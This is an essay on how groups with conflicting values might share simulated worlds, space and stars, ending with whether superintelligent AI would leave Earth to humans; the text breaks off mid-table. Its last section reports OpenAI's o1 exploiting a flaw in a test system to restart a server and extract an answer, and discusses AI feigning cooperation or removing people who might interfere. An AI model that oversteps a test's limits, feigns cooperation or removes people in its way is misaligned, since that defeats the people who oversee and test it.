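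Owners also might not choose a good that everybody shares. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and a nationalist values a unit of national glory at 0.01 and a unit of the shared good at 0.0001. If each member of a coalition contributes one unit, joining with a billion fellow nationalists is worth 10 million to the nationalist, while joining with all humanity is worth only 1 million. The nationalists would fund their nation. A larger coalition might vote to keep vast regions as nature reserves, or to punish wrongdoers far more than they deserve, and a taxpayer who found this abhorrent would have to help pay for it.

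## Private simulated worlds and objections to what others do in them

If the universe were divided into regions by values, people in each region would still have neighbours who want something else. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving every person a simulated universe of their own. Someone who wanted to be a king could then have a kingdom without taking land or subjects from anybody.

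Yampolskiy proposes private simulated worlds as a solution to a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He divides the problem into three steps: learning each person's values, combining them into a set that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the second step is the hardest, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. Private worlds avoid that step because the AI running each world has to satisfy only one person.

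The proposal still needs the other two steps to succeed, and Yampolskiy assumes that an AI can learn a person's values accurately. He illustrates how hard it is to state a wish safely with the Open-Source Wish Project, a volunteer effort to word common wishes so that nothing could go wrong. Its wish for immortality specifies how fast the body must heal and how many times the wisher must repeat a phrase to become younger, but Yampolskiy still considers it far from foolproof. A mistake would matter more in a private world, because the AI that misunderstood its user would also control everything the user saw.

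### Sharing a world and leaving it

A person could enter their simulated world with their biological brain, which would receive simulated sights and sounds while robots looked after their body. Or they could enter as an emulation, a working copy of their mind run on a computer. Emulations would be easier to back up and edit, but someone who kept their biological brain would have a better claim to be the same person who chose to enter. Either kind of user could undo actions they regretted.

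Users could also visit one another's worlds and take home values they discovered there. Two people could live together if they agreed on values that suited them both. The shared world would fit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy adds a "divorce" option. People who want real company therefore still have to combine their values, but the problem is milder because, unlike most emigrants, anyone who dislikes the compromise has a comfortable world to return to.

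But people can use this option only if they know about it. Yampolskiy suggests making users forget that they live in a simulation, to spare them "solipsism syndrome", a feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. Like the people behind Nardo's firewalls, someone who had forgotten could not ask to leave. At the very least, the system would have to restore each user's memories from time to time and ask whether they wanted to continue.

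### What somebody must control outside

The worlds would run on physical computers, which need energy, repairs and protection. Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for the physical world and share out its resources. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes. A trillion universes would give ten billion people a hundred each. Yampolskiy also suggests copying people at different points in their lives and giving each copy its own world. Anyone who made a copy for every year of a hundred-year life would use up their allowance. The groups would still have to settle the disputes over growth and fair shares, but these would be about computing power instead of land.

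Yampolskiy expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people have moved out of it. There would be fewer possible attackers, but also fewer people able to stop an attack, and those inside the simulations might never learn that one had begun. He acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's worlds or the physical world. He also says that if an AI failed, the damage would stay inside the simulation it ran. That is true of a fault in one world's AI, but not of a fault in the operating system or in a design that all the worlds share.

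He leaves the security of the computers to future work. Until someone does it, the scheme depends on a common authority more powerful than Alexander's UniGov, because whoever controlled the hardware could rewrite or switch off any world.

### Who would be better off

Yampolskiy claims that private worlds are "strictly superior" for all possible agents, except those who value making other agents' worlds fit their values less well. This exception seems to cover only spiteful people. But suppose a woman opposes torture without wishing to frustrate torturers. She would be delighted if they lost interest in torture and had everything else they wanted. As long as they want to torture, though, she can get what she wants only if they don't get what they want. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore false unless the exception includes her, in which case it also includes nearly everyone who has values about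 others' conduct, which is a large part of humanity.

She might still accept the scheme if she gained enough from it. Suppose she would rate her life at 70 in a shared society that banned torture and at 100 in a private world, but the second rating would fall by 0.00001 for each world elsewhere that contained torture. Three million such worlds, or 3 in every 10,000 if there were ten billion worlds, would cancel her gain.

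The claim also fails for people who want something to be true of the outside world. A conservationist wants real forests to survive. A man in love with a woman who doesn't love him can have a simulated woman who does, but he wants the real woman to love him. A total utilitarian may think that ten billion private worlds are a poor use of the computers. Private simulated worlds suit people who care mostly about their own experiences and the company of a few willing friends.

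### The other inhabitants

Yampolskiy imagines that the other characters in a private world could be "philosophical zombies", which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. He allows owners to be malevolent and their worlds to be unjust. This is harmless if the characters feel nothing, but nobody can reliably tell whether a program that behaves like a terrified person is terrified. If it is, a single owner could create billions of victims.

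The scheme also undermines itself if the characters are conscious. Under it, every sentient being is entitled to a universe that suits them, so each character would be entitled to one too. Cruel owners would then lose their victims, and kind owners might lose their friends. The new worlds might also contain conscious characters, who would need worlds of their own.

If the characters in a private world feel nothing, its owner is alone. A simulated wife might laugh at her husband's jokes and cry at his funeral, but she would not have loved him. Some owners wouldn't mind. Others would want to be loved and wouldn't be, however well the AI hid this from them, so by the scheme's own standard their worlds would fit them badly.

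Designers could look for something in between. One conscious AI could play every character, as an actor can play a dying man without dying. The owner would have one real companion, but the arrangement would be safe only if an AI can act out terror in full detail without feeling any. Or the characters could be conscious and free to leave, but designed to enjoy serving the owner. Their consent would mean very little, because the owner would have chosen what they wanted before they existed.

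### Nozick's experience machine

Even a world without victims might lack something valuable. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide" and expected people to refuse. He concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, because they want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. In its retelling of the argument, the New Statesman (2025) gives the example that we value being kind as well as feeling that we are.

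Philosophers have since become less sure what a refusal to enter the machine proves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend, in which philosophers argue that readers often fail to imagine the case as Nozick set it up. For example, readers may bring in moral concerns and refuse because they don't want to abandon their families.

Another possible reason people refuse Nozick's experience machine is status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case by asking people to imagine that their present lives were simulated and that they could unplug. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should want to leave this one. But participants divided roughly evenly when told nothing about life outside, and most wanted to stay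 when told that they were prisoners there. His later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, agrees that Nozick's version can't support a decisive argument, but finds that status quo bias affects the alternative versions too, and reports experiments meant to produce a fairer version.

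These findings make people's refusal of a simulated life weaker evidence that they value reality, but they don't show that reality has no value. Someone who stays in a simulation after forty years may be loyal to the life they have built there, and a person can care about reality without caring about it more than anything else.

Yampolskiy's worlds also avoid part of Nozick's objection. Nozick's users receive experiences chosen in advance, whereas the owner of a private world makes decisions as events unfold. If she finds a difficult mathematical proof there, she has really found it. Courage is harder when she can undo whatever happens, and kindness is impossible without somebody to be kind to. The shortcomings of a private world therefore depend mostly on who else is in it, and people who can visit one another lack much less than people who live among simulated characters who aren't conscious.

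### Three civilisations that can't bear one another

Outsiders who learned that another world had victims would have to decide whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, imagined such a decision in his science-fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

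In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human starship meets a species whose parents have hundreds of children and eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they beg for their lives. The custom began when the species' ancestors couldn't feed all their young and punished any parent who spared their own. Technology now allows the Babyeaters to have one child at a time, but they see the sacrifice as the centre of morality, and their word for "good" means eating children. The crew can't accept leaving the Babyeaters alone, exterminating them or ruling them for ever.

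Then a third, far more advanced species arrives, called the Superhappies. They have abolished pain among themselves, and they are as horrified that humans let their children suffer as humans are by the Babyeaters. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only children who were not yet conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and more complex pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, the other two species would start eating their own infants before they became conscious. The Superhappies intend to force the Babyeaters to comply.

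Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change, and many people kill themselves, and sometimes their children, before it happens. In the other, the crew blow up the star Huygens, the Superhappies' only route to the rest of humanity, and kill about 15 billion people who live there. This separation doesn't depend on tolerance, because the Superhappies can no longer reach the humans they pity. The crew had considered destroying a different star, which would have saved Huygens but also cut off the Babyeaters, leaving their children to be eaten. Destroying Huygens separates humanity from the Superhappies but leaves the Superhappies free to intervene against the Babyeaters.

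### Intervention and restraint

The main argument for intervention is that the victims never agreed to the border. The Babyeaters' children gain nothing from their parents' self-government or from outsiders' ignorance. One of Yudkowsky's characters is glad that the humans found the Babyeaters, because the children would have died anyway and now somebody might save them.

But a rule that lets humans rescue the Babyeaters' children also lets the Superhappies alter humans. The victims' protests don't distinguish the two cases, because human children with broken fingers also want the pain to stop, as the Superhappies point out. Being eaten is far worse than breaking a finger, but each species would judge for itself what was bad enough to justify force, and only the strongest could act on its judgement. Any conqueror could claim to be rescuing somebody, and groups that feared such a judgement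 would have reason to arm.

After a rescue, the humans would also have to govern the Babyeater children indefinitely or change their nature, because the children would grow up wanting to eat their own young. Persuasion might be no kinder. The crew's psychologist fears that the Babyeaters, who have no concept of forgiveness, would exterminate themselves if they came to see the practice as wrong.

The crew in the story also soon know for certain that the children suffer, whereas real outsiders who looked into a simulated world might see a massacre without knowing whether anyone in it could feel. Restraint is wiser when the victims may not exist or when a rescue would mean war, but the case for acting is much stronger when the suffering is clear and easy to stop. Stopping it could be very easy in a simulated world, because whoever ran the hardware could pause the program without a fight, though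 they could also pause a world they merely disliked.

### Privacy, inspection or payment

Full privacy gives owners the most autonomy, but everyone else must trust that no world contains victims or a plan to attack. On ordinary computers, the operator can read whatever is running, so privacy depends on the operator's promise not to look. Some forms of encryption let a computer work on data it can't read, though much more slowly, and these could guarantee privacy. Nobody could then help a victim, or an owner whose own AI had gone wrong. Yampolskiy would have to choose between keeping what happens in a private universe private, as he hopes, and collecting data on users' decisions, which he calls a "goldmine" for assessing users and improving AI.

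Inspectors could instead look for a short list of forbidden acts, such as creating beings in order to make them suffer, copying a living person without permission, holding anyone who has asked to leave, and attacking the outside world. An automated inspector could report only these acts and delete everything else it read. Most owners would lose little autonomy, since they could still do as they liked with characters that feel nothing.

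Even a good inspector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one world in 10,000 contains a victim and that the inspector judges 99 per cent of worlds correctly, whether or not they contain one. Among ten billion worlds, it would catch 990,000 of the million with victims but accuse about 100 million innocent owners. Only about one accused owner in a hundred would be guilty. An alarm should therefore lead inspectors to pause the world and look more closely before anyone is punished. Pausing would do little harm if everyone inside were software, because they could carry on afterwards without having noticed.

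Owners would also have to trust that the list of forbidden acts would stay short. Some people are disgusted by the torture of even an unfeeling character, and they would campaign to forbid it. The founders could limit the list to acts that have a victim, but groups disagree about who can be a victim. They could require nearly everyone to agree to any addition. That would protect owners from a majority's disgust, but it would also leave any kind of victim the founders had overlooked without protection.

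Paying owners of private worlds to stop what others object to does not take away their autonomy, because they can refuse. Ord notes that Victoria, the vegetarian in his example, could pay strangers to stop eating meat, and that those who cared little about meat would accept. Owners could make similar deals, but these would need inspection too, unless the buyer trusted the seller to stop, and they could encourage threats.

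Objectors may struggle to find anything the owner would accept as payment. An owner whose world already provides everything they want may have no use for more computing power, and people who regard a practice as sacred may not sell at any price. The Superhappies offer to change their own values as a kind of payment to the Babyeaters, and resort to force when the Babyeaters refuse. Payment also treats the victim's safety as the owner's property, and the victim has no say in the sale. Payment is a reasonable way to settle objections to customs that hurt nobody. For beings who can suffer, inspection is better despite its false alarms, because their safety then doesn't depend on whether a stranger can afford the owner's price.

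## Whether distance in space keeps the peace

An inspector can pause a simulated world because the computer running it is within reach, but nobody could pause a settlement around another star. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away and nothing travels faster than light, so even a message would take over four years to arrive. Groups that far apart would be hard to attack, but also hard to watch, reassure or rescue.

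### Torres and Deudney against settling space

The philosopher Émile Torres made the pessimistic case in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) and summarised it the same year in Nautilus. In Torres's account, settlers would adapt to different planets and habitats, mostly by redesigning their own bodies and minds, and would develop their own languages, religions and governments. In time they would become separate species that could hardly read one another's intentions. One species might doubt that another was conscious, and so feel no duty towards it. These groups would face a security dilemma, and each would arm against the rest.

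People on Earth escape that dilemma through a state strong enough to punish attackers, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan. Torres argues that no state could do this across space. A signal sent in 2018 to the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, would arrive in 2038. A police ship leaving at the same time and travelling at a quarter of light speed would arrive around 2100, and Earth would hear of its arrival around 2120. Torres doubts that threats of retaliation could replace the police, because a victim with billions of possible enemies might never learn which one had attacked. Even a peaceful group might then strike first, out of fear that a neighbour would. Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as it can.

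Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) examines this argument premise by premise and finds that it supports a weaker conclusion than Torres sometimes suggests. The premises imply that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war in space, not that one is likely. Torres thinks the possibility is enough, because we should choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. But staying on one crowded planet has terrible worst outcomes too. The post adds that people who reason from worst outcomes are the ones most likely to attack a neighbour over a speculative threat.

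The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's paper, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that even settlements within the solar system would be far enough apart to become separate and suspicious societies, but close enough to attack each other. Anyone able to steer large masses through space to protect a planet could also aim them at it. Rulers who control a habitat's air could easily become tyrants. Deudney would give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and use space to help people on Earth, for example by monitoring arms agreements.

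*Dark Skies* (2020), a Centauri Dreams review of Deudney's book, argues that a ban on settling space would not stop the technologies he fears. It says people on Earth would still redesign their bodies and build machines out of molecules, because the advantages are too great to forgo. That seems right, but Deudney's point about geography still holds, because a ban would at least keep everyone within reach of a common authority.

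### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). His best point is that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, which he considers trivial. Messages between neighbouring stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays ancient empires coped with, especially if people live much longer. He argues that only delays of thousands of years or more, across the galaxy or between galaxies, would have the effects Torres describes. The comparison with ancient empires shows that some government over nearby stars is possible, but those empires also often fought their own provinces.

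Ćirković also argues that people will become more diverse even if they never leave Earth. If diversity leads to war, it should do so sooner on one planet, where enemies can easily reach each other. Torres's reasoning would then justify suppressing diversity everywhere. Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant because he thinks the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity.

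He is less convincing when he predicts that our distant descendants will be peaceful because they will have lost the aggression that natural selection gave us. In Fearon's account of war, two calm and calculating parties can still fight if neither can trust the other's promises.

Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing. People with saturating values and a star of their own would have little reason to. But people with linear values would want the neighbours' star too, and people with values about others' conduct would care what happened there. Even people whose only concern was their own safety would want to know whether the neighbours were arming.

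### Two settlements 100 light years apart

Suppose two settlements, A and B, are 100 light years apart and have promised each other not to build fleets for an attack. In year 0, A's telescopes pick up what may be a fleet under construction at B. The light left B a century ago, so the fleet may already be on its way. A asks for an explanation. B receives the question in year 100, and its answer reaches A in year 200, describing B as it was a century earlier. If A strengthens its defences while it waits, B will see this and may suspect that A is preparing to attack. At this distance, a misunderstanding could grow for two centuries, even one that two governments on Earth could clear up in an afternoon.

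Sending inspectors wouldn't be any faster. At 90 per cent of light speed they would need 111 years to reach B, and their first report would take another 100. Inspectors already living at B could report sooner, but their news would still be a century old when A received it.

The same delay hampers an attacker. If B launches its fleet at 90 per cent of light speed, its latest picture of A is 100 years old at launch and 211 years old on arrival. If A grows by 1 per cent a year, it will be about eight times as large as the settlement B decided to attack. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, calls any interstellar attack "a hazardous gamble", largely because of this lag. It adds that other civilisations may not want to live near one that has wiped out a neighbour, and may join forces against it.

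A gets less warning if the fleet travels faster. If the fleet launches from D light years away and travels at a fraction v of light speed, it arrives D/v years after launch. Light from the launch reaches A after D years, so A has D/v − D years of warning.

| Speed of the fleet | Arrives after | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 200 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 111 years | 11 years |
| 99% | 101 years | 1 year |

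These figures assume that A sees the launch. Even so, they compare well with the Cold War. No weapon can travel between stars faster than a message, but during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from Khrushchev, while missiles could have arrived within about half an hour.

Whether allies can help depends on where they live. Suppose B, 100 light years from A, launches a fleet at 90 per cent of light speed. A sees the launch and calls an ally 50 light years away, on the far side from B. The ally gets the call 150 years after the launch, and its ships, travelling as fast as the attackers, reach A about 95 years after the attack. An ally halfway between A and B would see the launch after 50 years, and its ships would arrive more than five years before the attackers. A settlement's safety could therefore depend on its neighbours,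 and isolated settlements at the edge of settled space would have to defend themselves.

### Whether a star system is easier to hold than to take

Small or isolated groups could survive without help under defence dominance, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems have this advantage, though he isn't confident. An attacker has to move huge resources across many light years, probably in plain view. It can't aim at particular places from afar, because the defender can keep moving things around at random. Dust is dangerous to a ship travelling near light speed, so a defender could surround its system with a cloud of it. MacAskill distinguishes defence dominance from whether protecting things is easier than destroying them. Nuclear weapons are purely destructive, but they favour defence in his sense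 because they deter stronger countries from invading.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar view about wars between whole galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he warns that he isn't a physicist. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes his argument that invaders' home galaxy can help them speed up, but nobody at the other end will help them slow down, so they must carry all their braking fuel. If fuel makes up nine-tenths of a ship, they launch ten tonnes for every tonne that lands. They then face an enemy with all its industry at hand. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, says the defender's advantage grows with distance.

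But defenders have that advantage only if they are prepared. Wiblin stresses that the analysis assumes a mature civilisation that has scattered itself across its galaxy in small, moving habitats. A civilisation that clusters around planets and stars is very vulnerable, because an attacker can predict their positions far in advance. Scattering also wastes energy, so a settlement must choose between productivity and safety. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several errors in Millidge's physics, one of them by a factor of ten billion, though it accepts that his main conclusion may still hold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident about defence dominance in space, and that their confidence astonishes him. His reaction seems fair, since nobody has yet fought such a war or built the machines for it.

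Even a large defensive advantage might not deter a patient attacker. Suppose a defender has put one year of its star's energy output into defences, and an attacker must use 100 times as much energy to overcome them. If the attacker wins, the captured star will replace that energy in 100 years, and a star like the Sun shines for billions. A group that already owned thousands of stars could wait that long. Ćirković replies that it would find easier targets elsewhere. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even if groups had settled 99 per cent of them, at least a billion would still be free. When the free ones ran out, defenders could threaten to wreck their own systems rather than surrender them, as both Ćirković and MacAskill suggest.

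That threat deters only an attacker who wants the territory. One who finds the defender's way of life abhorrent might be glad to see the place destroyed, and could destroy it without landing or even slowing down. Wiblin thinks such an attacker could usually get what it wanted with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. But the defender would have to be willing to make a deal, and the attacker would have to wait two centuries for a reply about a practice it considers torture.

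Defence dominance also comes too late to protect anyone at the start of space settlement. MacAskill notes that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. The craft could carry an AI and machines to build industry on arrival. Whoever controlled that much of the Sun's energy could therefore claim nearly all of these stars and galaxies within hours, and defence dominance would then help them keep them. The struggle over who launched first would take place in the solar system Deudney describes, where enemies are only minutes or hours apart at light speed.

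### Damage that no border stops

All of this assumes that an attack hits one place. Some physicists have considered whether empty space is only temporarily stable. If so, a disturbance might tip it into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Ćirković calls this pure speculation that nobody should worry about. Natural particle collisions far more energetic than any machine has produced have not set it off in billions of years. This is good evidence that today's experiments are safe, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't trigger the change on purpose.

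If any group could cause such damage, the number of groups would matter more than the distance between them, because each extra group might be one of the destroyers in Forethought's model of space owners. Jordan Stone argues from dangers of this kind in an online essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*. A reader replied that superintelligent AI would by then control every settled region and prevent anybody from causing a disaster, and that backups elsewhere could restore whatever was lost. Stone answered that most of these dangers spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so they would reach the backups too. The reader's first suggestion is more promising, but it amounts to a common authority with an agent in every settlement. Groups could still choose their own laws and customs, but they would have to let all their laboratories be inspected. The safest time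 to install the inspectors would be before anyone left, since a group that had already gone could refuse them. Until the inspectors were in place, people who took the danger seriously would have a strong reason to stop everyone else from leaving.

### How cosmic expansion separates galaxies

Even damage that set out today at the speed of light would never reach the furthest galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the most distant galaxies we can still affect are now about 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance contains the 20 billion or so galaxies in Forethought's estimate, roughly 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Its edge moves inwards by one light year every year, putting three or four more galaxies out of reach.

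Even fewer galaxies could ever answer a message. A signal and its reply together have to cover twice the distance before the expansion of space cuts them off, so the limit for a conversation is half of 16.5 billion light years. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so only about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are close enough. Settlers in the other 17.5 billion could never report back, even if they had travelled there at the speed of light, so nobody on Earth could learn whether they had kept their promises.

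In somewhat more than 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off every cluster or group of galaxies from all the others. Ćirković counts this loss of contact in favour of Torres, presumably because no government could span the separate clusters and groups. But civilizations that can never exchange a signal can't attack each other either.

It would also come far too late. The last of these separations is more than 100 billion years away, while the Sun will use up its main fuel in about 5 billion. Any groups that want the same nearby stars will have fought over them or divided them long before then. Galaxies within the same group will never separate this way, because gravity holds them together. Our group, the Local Group, includes the Milky Way, Andromeda and more than 50 others.

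A few settlers could be safe from each other much earlier. If two ships travelled 6 billion light years in opposite directions at nearly light speed, the expansion of the universe would have cut them off from each other by the time they landed. But both ships would have started from the solar system, which their owners would have had to share peacefully until the ships left.

These dates also depend on dark energy, which drives the expansion, staying constant. Measurements published in 2025 by DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, are tentative evidence that it may be weakening. If it is, more galaxies might be reachable, and the permanent separation might come later or never.

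### Treaties that AI would enforce

Torres assumes that a common authority has to send help from a centre, but settlers could instead take with them an AI system that enforces a treaty wherever they go. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how this might work, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The parties write a treaty and train an AI to uphold it. They ensure that every military and police AI on each side obeys the treaty, reports attempts to build systems that don't, and refers doubtful cases to the enforcing AI. They also store copies of the original enforcing AI in many places. If its successors change as they learn, the parties can run an old copy to check whether they still interpret the treaty as it was meant.

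This would be a self-enforcing agreement. It would solve the commitment problem in Fearon's account, because even if one side grew stronger, its own army would refuse to attack. It would also work without messages, because the enforcers at A and B could each stop a fleet being built locally without first spending 200 years consulting each other.

The treaty depends on an initial check in which each side examines the other's AI systems and confirms that all of them, including any hidden ones, will follow it. Forethought thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in understanding how such systems work internally, but nobody can do it today. A single concealed factory could produce an army that doesn't follow the treaty. Even honest enforcers might come to disagree, because A and B would each have to interpret the treaty separately in situations nobody had foreseen when it was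 written. If each concluded that the other had broken it, two very capable systems would have a duty to act against each other.

A treaty that works perfectly could also make unfair rules permanent. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African government taking part. If an enforcer of the kind Forethought describes had been given those rules, it would still be upholding them and preventing any revolt. MacAskill points out that if star systems went to whoever arrived first, or to the highest bidder in an auction, the groups that were strongest or richest at the time could stay so indefinitely. Their descendants might not object, because their parents could design them to approve.

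MacAskill therefore favours delaying large-scale space settlement and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. This is sensible while everyone still lives near enough to renegotiate, but a temporary authority may not stay temporary. In his own example, a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure its position for the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. Fearon's reasoning about shifts in power also implies that an agreement with an expiry date gives every party a reason to prepare for its end.

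It might be better to fix a few rules permanently, such as the ban on attack and the right to leave, and leave the shares open to revision. Revising them would be slow. Collecting votes from every settlement within 100 light years would take 200 years, and collecting them from the whole Milky Way could take over 100,000. The founders could set fixed dates for reviews, so that nobody had to wait for a proposal to arrive. But they would have to hold back some stars to hand out at those reviews, because a group that had lived somewhere for 10,000 years wouldn't give it up after losing a vote.

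### Whether the fastest groups crowd out the rest

Groups that never attack anyone could still end up with almost everything by reaching it first. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, settlers who use most of the resources they find to launch the next wave reach new star systems before those who stay to enjoy the systems they already have. After enough waves, the settlers who put the most into speed hold the frontier, and much of the wealth behind it has been used up in reaching it.

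A group that launches later can still reach most of space first if its ships are slightly faster. Suppose a careful group launches its ships at 99 per cent of light speed, and a hasty group follows 1,000 years later at 99.9 per cent, which takes only about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. The hasty group catches up after about 110,000 light years. The careful group would still be first to every star in the Milky Way, but the hasty one would be first to Andromeda and nearly everything beyond. Defence dominance would make this worse for the careful group, which could never dislodge the hasty group from the places it reached first. People with saturating values would hardly mind, because they would have a whole galaxy, but those who hoped to fill distant space with something good would lose nearly all of it.

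In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates two versions of this problem. In one, everybody would rather go slowly and waste less, but nobody dares to. The groups could solve that by dividing the galaxies before launch, since a group with a guaranteed share gains nothing by racing. In the other, some group cares only about expanding and consuming as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", and a group that holds them has no interest in a deal to slow down. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would never do that, because it would want to make the galaxy into paperclips.

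Carlsmith doubts that groups with better values can always copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then pursue their own aims afterwards. A group that refuses to lie, or has fragile humans to protect, can't copy every strategy. A group that wants its distant colonies to share its values must work to make sure they do, while one that doesn't care can scatter colonies freely. This last handicap applies directly to groups that separate to preserve a way of life.

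How much locusts could gain is uncertain. If ships can reach every galaxy directly from the solar system, burning the ones along the way may add little, and all groups will soon be travelling close to the same maximum speed. Carlsmith also says a universe of locusts might not be worthless, because locusts would have to be intelligent, and consciousness may come with intelligence. He still thinks the best futures would require somebody to keep such values from arising or becoming powerful. This frightens him too, because anyone with the power to do that could also suppress anything else. Under a plan of separation, whoever held this power would have to judge which groups were too fond of growth to be allowed to leave.

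Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a 2025 talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, he argued that human kindness and friendship came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperated beat those that didn't. AI systems competing with one another might therefore develop something similar. But he named conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good communication and a memory of who had cheated. Settlements 100 light years apart could exchange only five questions and answers in a thousand years, and each might change beyond recognition between exchanges. They would have little chance to build habits of trust as neighbours do.

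A reader of the talk raised another doubt, which applies at any distance. A sufficiently capable AI could work out when cooperation would benefit it and cooperate for that reason alone, without ever coming to value friendship. Its partners might not be able to tell it from an AI that did value friendship until it no longer needed them.

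## Whether far more powerful AI systems would leave Earth to humans

Swiss cantons and well-prepared star systems can impose heavy losses on an attacker. If AI systems became far more capable than people, humans might have no way to do that. In that case, whether humans kept the Earth would depend on the AI systems' goals.

People who favour building far more powerful AI systems quickly often answer that space has enough room for both AI and humans. They argue that an AI with its own goals could have the rest of the solar system, and later the galaxy, so it would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone.

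### What the Earth would cost

The Earth's share of the Sun's light gives a rough measure of "almost nothing". The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at the Earth's distance d its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so its share is πR²/(4πd²), or (R/2d)². With R = 6,370 km and d = 149.6 million km, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

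An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap to keep the Earth in daylight. Each year, it would lose about as much energy through the gap as the Sun emits in a seventieth of a second.

An AI that spared the Earth might have to give up more than sunlight, though. The essay *On Eating the Sun* (2025) treats the Sun as material for building computers, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. An AI that left the Sun intact for our benefit would be giving up far more than a few parts in ten billion. Sparing the Earth would also be a larger sacrifice at the beginning, when a new AI would have all its factories and power stations on the Earth and could reach little else.

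### Why a small cost may still be too much

Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the Babyeaters, answered the sunlight argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault could send you $77 without noticing, but his wealth doesn't make him want to. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with linear values would likewise take all the sunlight unless it cared about something on the Earth.

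Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* on the forum LessWrong thought the comparison with Arnault unfair. Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one reader's estimate. Yudkowsky answers that even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until he was broke, he would make only about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Another reader pointed out that humans would be asking to keep what they already had rather than asking for a gift, like the founder of a tiny company who asks for a $77 pension after Arnault has taken it over and made a fortune from it. The real Arnault would probably agree to pay. This comparison describes our position better, but it relies on Arnault's human sense of fairness, and whether an AI would have one is in dispute.

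An AI might also be content to stop once it had enough. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built one that wanted only a solar panel in the woods, he argues, the company would call the project a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had never started because of a fault. The model found another flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer.

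Persistence doesn't have to mean pursuing every available resource, however. One of the LessWrong readers mentioned AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which often let a lead of 2.5 points shrink to half a point near the end of a game because it was trained to win, regardless of the margin. This is a fair counterexample, but AlphaGo gave away points only when its win was secure. An AI with a modest goal might have no use for the Earth's sunlight and still get rid of people who could interfere with that goal.

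### How little concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued, and Shulman broadly agrees, that an AI might care slightly about the weaker beings that already exist. Because the solar system is so large, very slight concern could be enough for it to leave Earth to humans. The table shows what an AI that controlled all the Sun's output would give up in three cases.

| What humans keep | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
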